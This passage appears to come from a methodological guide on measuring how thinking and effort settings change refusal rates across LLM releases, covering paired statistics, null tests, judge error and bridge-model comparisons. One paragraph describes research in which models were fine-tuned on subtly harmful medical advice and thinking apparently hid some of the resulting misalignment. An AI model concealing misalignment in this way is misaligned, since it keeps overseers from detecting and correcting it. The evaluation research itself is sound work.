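The researchers object that code with an empty field doesn't specify how the model ran, which makes its results hard to reproduce. A team might also believe its program reasons carefully about every request when reasoning is shallow or off. Leaving the field empty is the only one of the nine smells that the researchers link to all four of their quality measures: robustness, performance, maintainability and reliability.

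They found at least one of the nine smells in 73.5 per cent of 692 open-source projects. That figure covers all nine, so it doesn't show how many projects leave reasoning effort unset. In a manual check, about 91 per cent of the problems their detection program reported were real, and it found about 72 per cent of those present.

They recommend setting the effort in every request and recording it. Their corrected example request sets the effort to `minimal` and keeps a temperature of 0.2. GPT-6 models don't accept that combination, so even carefully specified code may need changes for a newer model. Setting an explicit level also doesn't protect against recalibration like Sonnet 5.5's.

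The catalogue lists an unspecified model version, the problem Kirgis and colleagues ran into, as a separate smell. If a developer sets the reasoning effort but uses a name like `gpt-5-chat-latest`, the provider can still replace the model behind that name.

A published result can also be hard to interpret when evaluators leave the reasoning setting unset. Kaplan argues that this setting is part of what a safety test measures, so testers should report it with the score.

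### What users now meet, and what training changed

People who compare two releases may want to know what users will now experience or what the developer's training changed. These questions need different comparisons.

A default-to-default comparison measures what changes for users. In the invented example, refusals fell by 20 points, and that is the right figure for someone deciding whether customers will notice a difference. The figure should include the effect of the setting, because the setting is part of what those customers receive. The test should use the same product as the customers, since defaults can differ between products. Opus 4.7, for instance, had different defaults in Claude Code and the API.

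To find out what training changed, an evaluator needs to run both releases under the same thinking setting, which is called a matched-setting comparison. In the example, the difference between releases is −4 points with thinking off and −10 with it on. Both results are correct, and averaging them would hide the fact that the releases differ more with thinking on.

A developer who already uses the new release may want to know what would happen if they turned thinking off. Comparing the new release with thinking on and off shows that refusals would rise by 16 points, so the old model's 10-point effect would be a poor guide.

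The most common mistake is to treat the difference between two releases at their default settings as evidence about training. A headline writer who claimed that new training had halved refusals would be attributing the whole 20-point fall to the weights, but no comparison at a matched setting shows a fall of more than 10 points.

For some pairs of releases, an outside evaluator can't test both models with thinking on and off. GPT-4.1 can't run with thinking on and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with it off, so the two have no matched thinking setting. Comparing them can show what changed for users, but not how much of the change came from thinking.

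## How can an evaluator tell the effect of the setting from the effect of the model?

An evaluator can separate the two effects by running both releases on the same prompts, with thinking on and with thinking off. This takes four sets of answers instead of two, plus repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. If the two releases have no thinking setting in common, the evaluator can't produce all four sets and has to use a less direct comparison.

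### Preparing the requests

Setting the thinking field and the effort level in every request is safest, even when the chosen value is the default. The exception is a default-to-default comparison, which requires leaving the field empty.

The testing program should save each request and response in full, with the date, the model name, the number of reasoning tokens and the reason the response ended. Without the token count, an evaluator can't tell a setting that had no effect from one that produced no thinking. The reason the response ended distinguishes finished answers from those that hit the output limit. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic, it also identifies requests that a safety classifier declined, which an evaluator may want to count separately from the model's own refusals.

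The order of the requests matters too. If an evaluator collects all the answers with thinking off, then all the answers with thinking on a week later, any change the provider made in between will look like an effect of thinking. The evaluator can avoid this by alternating between the settings or choosing the order at random.

### Repeating a test with nothing changed

The null test that Kaplan used on his fine-tuned models works on any model. An evaluator runs the model twice with the same prompts and settings, and any difference between the results is noise.

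*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* sent three models the same thousands of prompts twice, days or weeks apart. The last column of the table shows how much each model's average position on the moral dilemmas changed between the two runs, with positions measured on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Model | Time between runs | Same answer both times | Change in average position |
|---|---|---|---|
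| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | Four weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | Two weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, effort `none` | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

About one in seven of Luna's answers changed, but its average position hardly moved because the changes cancelled out. Someone who compared a handful of its answers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had updated the model.

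The repeated prompts also cast doubt on one apparent effect of wording. Luna's tendency to answer "no" to both of two opposing questions was 0.18 higher with one wording than with another, and the 95 per cent interval just excluded zero. But the result for a control question with the same text in both versions changed by 0.17 between the same two periods, so the new wording may not have caused the difference. One control question isn't enough to be sure.

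The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the size of the effect. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that an evaluator needs at least nine runs to tell whether a model's scores vary too much for a five-point difference to be reliable. After 30 runs, their typical 95 per cent interval was less than two points wide.

A null test can't reveal a mistake that affects every run in the same way, such as an output limit that is too low. When Potatmitis and colleagues improved their prompts and the programs that read the answers, average scores rose, but the variation between runs stayed about the same. So an evaluator also needs to check that the test detects a real change. Kaplan did this by training models on known amounts of harmful advice. Outside evaluators usually can't retrain a commercial model, but they can add an instruction that should change its behaviour and see whether the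 test detects the difference.

### Turning thinking on and off

A same-model toggle puts the same prompts to one model with thinking on and with it off. Suppose an evaluator does this with 200 prompts and counts refusals:

| | Refuses with thinking on | Answers with thinking on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with thinking off | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Answers with thinking off | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 62 | 138 | 200 |

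Thinking removes 30 refusals and adds 12, so the total falls from 80 to 62, or from 40 to 31 per cent.

To find the uncertainty in that figure, the evaluator can score each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0, and subtract the thinking-on score from the thinking-off score for each prompt. The difference D is +1 for 30 prompts, −1 for 12 and 0 for the other 158. The standard error, which measures how much the average difference would vary from one sample of prompts to another, is

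SE = √(Var(D) / n) = √(0.203 / 200) ≈ 0.032

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, so it runs from about 2.8 to 15.2 points. The evaluator can be fairly confident that thinking reduces refusals on prompts like these, but much less sure of the size of the reduction.

Someone who had only the two totals would have to treat them as separate samples:

SE = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 200) ≈ 0.048

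This gives an interval from about −0.3 to 18.3 points. It includes zero, so the same answers now appear consistent with thinking having no effect.

### Why pairing helps

The calculation from the totals has to allow for the chance that one mode received more of the prompts that tend to cause refusals. That can't have happened here, because both modes received the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses the gain as

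Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 × Cov / n

where Cov, the covariance, is large when the same prompts tend to cause refusals in both modes. In the example, 50 prompts do so and 108 cause none in either. Pairing therefore cuts the variance by more than half, and an unpaired test would need about 450 prompts in each mode to be as precise. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends pairing wherever two models answer the same questions. The same reasoning applies to two settings of one model.

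The totals alone don't determine the paired interval. If thinking had removed 18 refusals and added none, the totals would still be 80 and 62, but the interval would run from 5.0 to 13.0 points. If it had removed 62 and added 44, the interval would run from −1.0 to 19.0, slightly wider than the unpaired interval. Readers can work out the paired interval only if the evaluator publishes how many prompts changed in each direction.

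Some of the 42 changes are probably chance. Suppose a null test with thinking off produced 24 changes, 13 in one direction and 11 in the other. It would then be wrong to say that thinking had changed the model's response to 42 prompts, although the net 9-point fall would still be a fair estimate.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times reduces prediction noise, and pairing results by question can greatly reduce data noise. Doing both may let an evaluator detect differences several times smaller than would otherwise be possible.

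Repeating questions brings diminishing returns. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of a model's score by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. To reduce it further, the evaluator needs more questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this can change the behaviour under test.

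### Where the usual interval is too narrow

Using 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the CLT in simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions and one model, intervals meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so 92.5 per cent of the time. With fewer questions they contained it less often, and intervals for paired comparisons had the same problem.

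When a model refuses none of 30 prompts, the usual formula gives a confidence interval from 0 to 0 per cent, which wrongly implies that the model certainly never refuses. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, runs from 0 to about 11 per cent. For small paired tests, they recommend Bayesian methods, which start with a range of possible rates and narrow it as results come in.

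The correction makes little difference to the 200-prompt example. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats the four outcomes in the table as equally likely gives a range of about 2.6 to 15.1 points. The correction would matter more on a set such as AIME, which has only 30 problems a year.

Related questions cause a bigger problem. Suppose the 200 prompts were 40 questions in five wordings each. If a model always responded the same way to all five wordings, the evaluator would have only 40 independent results, and the interval would widen to about −5 to 23 points. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Kaplan deals with this by treating each question, with all its wordings, as one unit.

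Many evaluators use a language model to judge whether a reply is a refusal. This adds uncertainty, because a different judge, or the same judge with different instructions, may decide differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53 to 70 per cent too small in tests of safety and ideology. Adding prompts makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a figure that still depends on one judge.

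Part of a judge's error may cancel when an evaluator compares a model with thinking on and off, so the evaluator shouldn't simply apply Messing's correction. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same on both sides. They may differ if thinking changes the style of the replies. For example, a judge biased towards long answers could score one mode higher even if the content were equally good. Scoring a sample with a second judge is a useful check.

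### Running both models in both modes

A crossed design tests every model under every setting. Suppose the evaluator also runs the new release on the 200 prompts, and it refuses 72 with thinking off and 40 with thinking on. Turning thinking on removes 44 refusals and adds 12, which lowers the release's refusal rate by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 23.0).

Refusals clearly fall in both models when thinking is on, and the effect is an estimated 7 points larger in the new model. If the changes in the two models are unrelated, the interval for that difference runs from about −2.4 to 16.4 points, so the evaluator can't tell whether thinking affects the new model more than the old one. If the rates stayed the same, it would take about 360 prompts for the interval to exclude zero. An evaluator needs to estimate this difference, called the interaction, to say how much of a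 change comes from the weights and how much from the default. A test large enough to measure the effect of thinking in each model may still be too small for that.

Leaving out one combination of model and setting can make it impossible to separate their effects. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with thinking off, then tested it with thinking on. The model still gave some misaligned answers. But they didn't test the trained model with thinking off, so we can't tell whether thinking hid some of the misalignment, as it did in Kaplan's smaller model.

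### Sweeping the effort levels

Testing two settings may not be enough to describe the effect of thinking. A test of only `none` and `high` would have missed the peak in GPT-5.4 mini's yes-no bias at low effort. An effort sweep runs the same prompts at every level the model accepts and records the reasoning tokens at each one.

With five levels there are ten pairs to compare, and one of them may look significant by chance. Choosing the main comparison before seeing the results reduces this risk.

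High effort also makes answers more likely to reach the output limit, so the evaluator needs a rule for unfinished answers. Suppose that in the 200-prompt test, 10 of the 138 replies counted as answers with thinking on had run out of tokens. Refusals still fall by 9 points if the model would have answered all 10, but by only 4 points if it would have refused them all. Carlon and colleagues use bounds of this kind when they can't reconstruct a run, counting it first as correct and then as incorrect.

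Raising the limit and rerunning all the prompts is better still. Rerunning only the unfinished prompts until each produces an answer can bias the results, because runs that finish may differ from runs that don't. Discarding the unfinished prompts has the same problem and also removes more hard prompts from one setting than from the other.

### Repeating the comparison on another date

A provider can change a model without changing its name, as probably happened to the GPT-5 model that Kirgis and colleagues tested twice, two months apart. Repeating every combination of model and setting on a second date can show whether the result lasts. Repeating only one of them would mix the effect of the date with the effect being tested.

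The evaluator can then compare the change between dates with the noise in a null test from a single day. In the repeated prompts from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*, Luna gave the same answer 85.7 per cent of the time after about 14 days and 82.5 per cent after about three. The three-day figure comes from only 126 prompts, but disagreement was no higher after 14 days than after three, so most of it was probably ordinary randomness.

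### The mistake of sorting answers by whether the model thought

An adaptive model tends to think more on harder prompts. Comparing the answers in a single run that involved thinking with those that didn't is therefore misleading, though it would avoid a second run.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and thinking has no effect on its answers. It gets 10 per cent of the easy questions wrong and 50 per cent of the hard ones. It thinks on 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones:

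| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 20 | 80 | 2 + 40 | 42% |
| Without thinking | 80 | 20 | 8 + 10 | 18% |

The error rate is 24 points higher when the model thinks, although thinking had no effect on it. Thinking could look harmful even if it had prevented some errors on the hard questions.

Carlon and colleagues found a related problem in runs still unfinished after a given number of tokens. At 8,192 tokens, only 18.7 per cent of Qwen3-14B's runs on the GPQA Diamond science questions were unfinished. As the token limit increased, accuracy among the unfinished runs levelled off, or rose and fell, even though overall accuracy kept improving. The model had stopped reasoning on some questions and continued on others, which changed the mix of questions left in the group.

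An evaluator can measure the effect of the setting by comparing all the answers given under each setting, whether or not the model thought. Medical researchers similarly compare patients by the drug they were assigned, even if some didn't take it. This method can make a real effect of thinking look small. On one set of dilemmas, Claude Opus 5 thought in about 22 per cent of calls at `max` effort. If thinking changed the rate of some behaviour by 10 percentage points in those calls, the overall rate would change by only about 2 points.

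Dividing the overall change by the share of calls with thinking would recover the 10 points only if the setting affects answers just by making the model think. That is doubtful for Claude, because Anthropic inserts the thinking configuration and effort level into the prompt. The result would also apply only to the prompts on which the model chose to think.

An evaluator can also run each prompt many times and compare the answers given with and without thinking, so that differences in difficulty between prompts don't affect the result. This works if whether the model thinks is random for a given prompt, which is plausible if its first token determines this. The method can't be used for prompts on which the model always thinks or never does. Comparing long and short thinking on the same prompt is riskier, because a model may think for longer after making a mistake.

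### A withdrawn claim about warmth

Huang and colleagues withdrew their claim that reasoning made models worse at "warm restraint", or knowing when to hold back advice. They had based it on three pairs of models. In each pair, the model built for reasoning scored about two points lower on a 10-point scale than a chat model from the same company.

| Reasoning model | Chat model | Difference in score |
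|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5.4 | −2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.92 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | −2.74 |

Three companies' models differed in the same direction by similar amounts, but the models in each pair also had different weights and training. In the OpenAI and DeepSeek pairs, the reasoning model was also the older one. Huang and colleagues found that newer generations generally did better in these conversations. Among Qwen models, generation predicted overall quality better than size did. Some of the apparent disadvantage of reasoning may therefore be due to the models' age.

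The test that overturned the claim compared each of 11 models with thinking on and off, using about 24 to 27 matched scenarios per model. Each scenario was a three-turn conversation in which another language model played the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies. Five models scored higher with thinking on and six scored lower, but none of the differences was significant. Huang and colleagues concluded that the earlier comparison had confounded the effect of reasoning with differences between models.

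The interval for the average change does not show a decrease, and its lower end of −0.17 is hard to reconcile with an average fall of about two points. Kaplan recommends reporting this kind of limit whenever a test finds no change, because "no significant difference" can otherwise mean only that the test was too small to detect one.

Huang and colleagues' summary, that reasoning mode doesn't affect warm restraint, is too strong for individual models. Thinking significantly increased warmth in three models: Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.33 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.15 and Qwen3.5-27B by 1.51. If thinking had no real effect, three significant increases in 11 well-calibrated tests would be very unlikely. With so few scenarios, the intervals may be too narrow, but the gains for Gemini and Qwen are large.

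The scores also depend on the judge. When GPT-5 was told to listen, its score rose by 3.46 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but by only 1.67 with GPT-5.4 and 1.50 with GLM-5 on the same conversations. For the toggle, the safest conclusion is that thinking didn't make these models noticeably worse on average, at least by one judge's scores.

### When two releases have no setting in common

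Providers sometimes replace every thinking option between two releases. The table shows which ones Anthropic accepts for four Sonnet models.

| Model | Thinking off | Token budget | Adaptive thinking | `between_tools` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 5 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have no thinking options in common, and Sonnet 4.5 has no effort levels. An evaluator could compare the models at their lowest settings, with thinking off on Sonnet 4.5 and `between_tools` on Sonnet 5.5. These settings are nearly equivalent only for questions that don't involve tools.

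The method works less well when the lowest setting still allows thinking, as `low` does on GPT-6.1 Sol. If the model uses reasoning tokens on almost no prompts, the comparison is still close to one with thinking off. If it often thinks, the evaluator can't fix this by keeping only the answers without thinking, because that would repeat the sorting mistake. Testing at the lowest settings also doesn't show how the two releases compare when both are thinking.

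**Using a bridge model**

A bridge model is a third release that accepts a setting from each of the other two. Sonnet 4.6 can run with thinking off, like Sonnet 4.5, and with adaptive thinking, like Sonnet 5.5. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 refuses 40 per cent of requests with thinking off, Sonnet 4.6 refuses 37 per cent with it off and 28 per cent with it on, and Sonnet 5.5 refuses 20 per cent with it on. The evaluator can then divide the total fall into three steps:

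−20 = (37 − 40) + (28 − 37) + (20 − 28) = −3 − 9 − 8

Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 with thinking off accounts for 3 points, turning thinking on in Sonnet 4.6 accounts for 9, and moving to Sonnet 5.5 with thinking on accounts for 8. Each step changes only the model or only the setting.

The split between the effect of the setting and the effect of the model depends on which model is used as the bridge, that is, run with thinking both off and on. If Sonnet 5 refused 35 per cent with thinking off and 24 per cent with it on, using it as the bridge would give a change of −5 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5, −11 from turning thinking on, and −4 from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5. Another bridge can give different steps because thinking can have a different effect in each model. No bridge can show how Sonnet 4.5 would behave with adaptive thinking or how Sonnet 5.5 would behave with thinking fully off,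 but running both bridges would at least show how much the split depends on the choice of bridge. For OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 could link GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, to GPT-6.1 Sol, because GPT-5.4 accepts both `none` and `low`.

Models can do different amounts of thinking at settings with the same name, so the evaluator should still check how many reasoning tokens each one used. An advantage of using Sonnet 5 as a bridge is that it divides text into tokens in the same way as Sonnet 5.5, so their counts are directly comparable. Counts from Sonnet 4.6 need an adjustment of about 30 per cent.

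**Plotting behaviour against realised tokens**

An evaluator can also run each release at several effort levels or token budgets and plot the refusal rate at each level against the average number of reasoning tokens. If the new release refuses less than the old one across the range of token counts that both curves cover, a difference in average thinking is unlikely to explain the whole change. This method doesn't rely on effort names, whose meaning can change between releases. Each point must include all the prompts run at that level.

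The curves can't show how the models behave at zero thinking tokens if neither model ever uses that few. Two models with the same average may distribute their thinking differently, with one thinking a little on every prompt and the other a lot on a few. Token counts from different companies' models aren't directly comparable either. Carlon and colleagues treat token positions in different model families as descriptive only, because each family divides text into tokens differently. If a model hardly thinks at any level, as was the case for Opus 5 on the moral dilemmas, its points will be too close together to form a curve for comparison.

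**Testing an open-weight model instead**

With an open-weight hybrid model, an evaluator can turn thinking on and off, read it, cut it short or replace it. These tests can show that a proposed effect is possible and help explain how it works. They can't measure the size of the effect in a closed commercial model, or even reliably predict its direction, since Kou and colleagues found signs of opposite effects in two versions of one open model.

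**Reporting only the change in defaults**

If none of these methods is practical, an evaluator can still report how the releases compare at their default settings, without attributing any difference to the weights or to the thinking setting.

For most pairs of releases, a bridge model gives the clearest answer if a suitable one is still available. Comparing both models at their lowest settings is cheaper and works well when token counts show that both hardly think. Effort curves are most useful when both releases always think and the evaluator wants to know whether one simply thinks more.

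### What outsiders can no longer test, or never could

Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can run the missing combinations or repeat a null test. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of its first models with a thinking switch. It has also removed Sonnet 4 from its own interface, though Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud still offer it. An evaluator who tests Sonnet 4 there and a newer model on Anthropic's interface has changed the platform as well as the model. Old answers remain useful if someone saved the exact prompts, settings and token counts, but they can't show how the model would have behaved in an untested mode. The full set of combinations is therefore worth running before a model's retirement date, even if the next release isn't out yet.

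Evaluators can measure whether turning thinking on changes a closed model's refusals, but hidden thinking limits what they can learn about why. They can't read the full thinking to find the step that changed the response. They also can't repeat the experiments that best explained the effect in open models, such as replacing the thinking with dots or stopping it partway and forcing an answer. A summary of the thinking doesn't solve this, because another model writes it and may leave out the step that mattered.

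### What a report should state

- The exact model names, the platform or product, and the dates of the tests.
- The thinking setting and effort level in each request, or the fact that the request left them out.
- The system prompt, tools and output limit.
- The share of calls in which the model thought, and the typical number and range of reasoning tokens.
- The number of separate questions, wordings of each question and answers per prompt.
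- The result for each combination of model and setting, including any that the provider doesn't allow.
- The number of prompts that gained the behaviour and the number that lost it, with a paired interval.
- The results of the null test and of the repeat on a second date.
- The number of unfinished answers, classifier refusals and answers from a substitute model, and how the evaluator counted them.
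- The judge that scored the answers, and how far a second judge agreed.
- Whether the conclusion is about what users will notice, what training changed, or what the thinking setting does.
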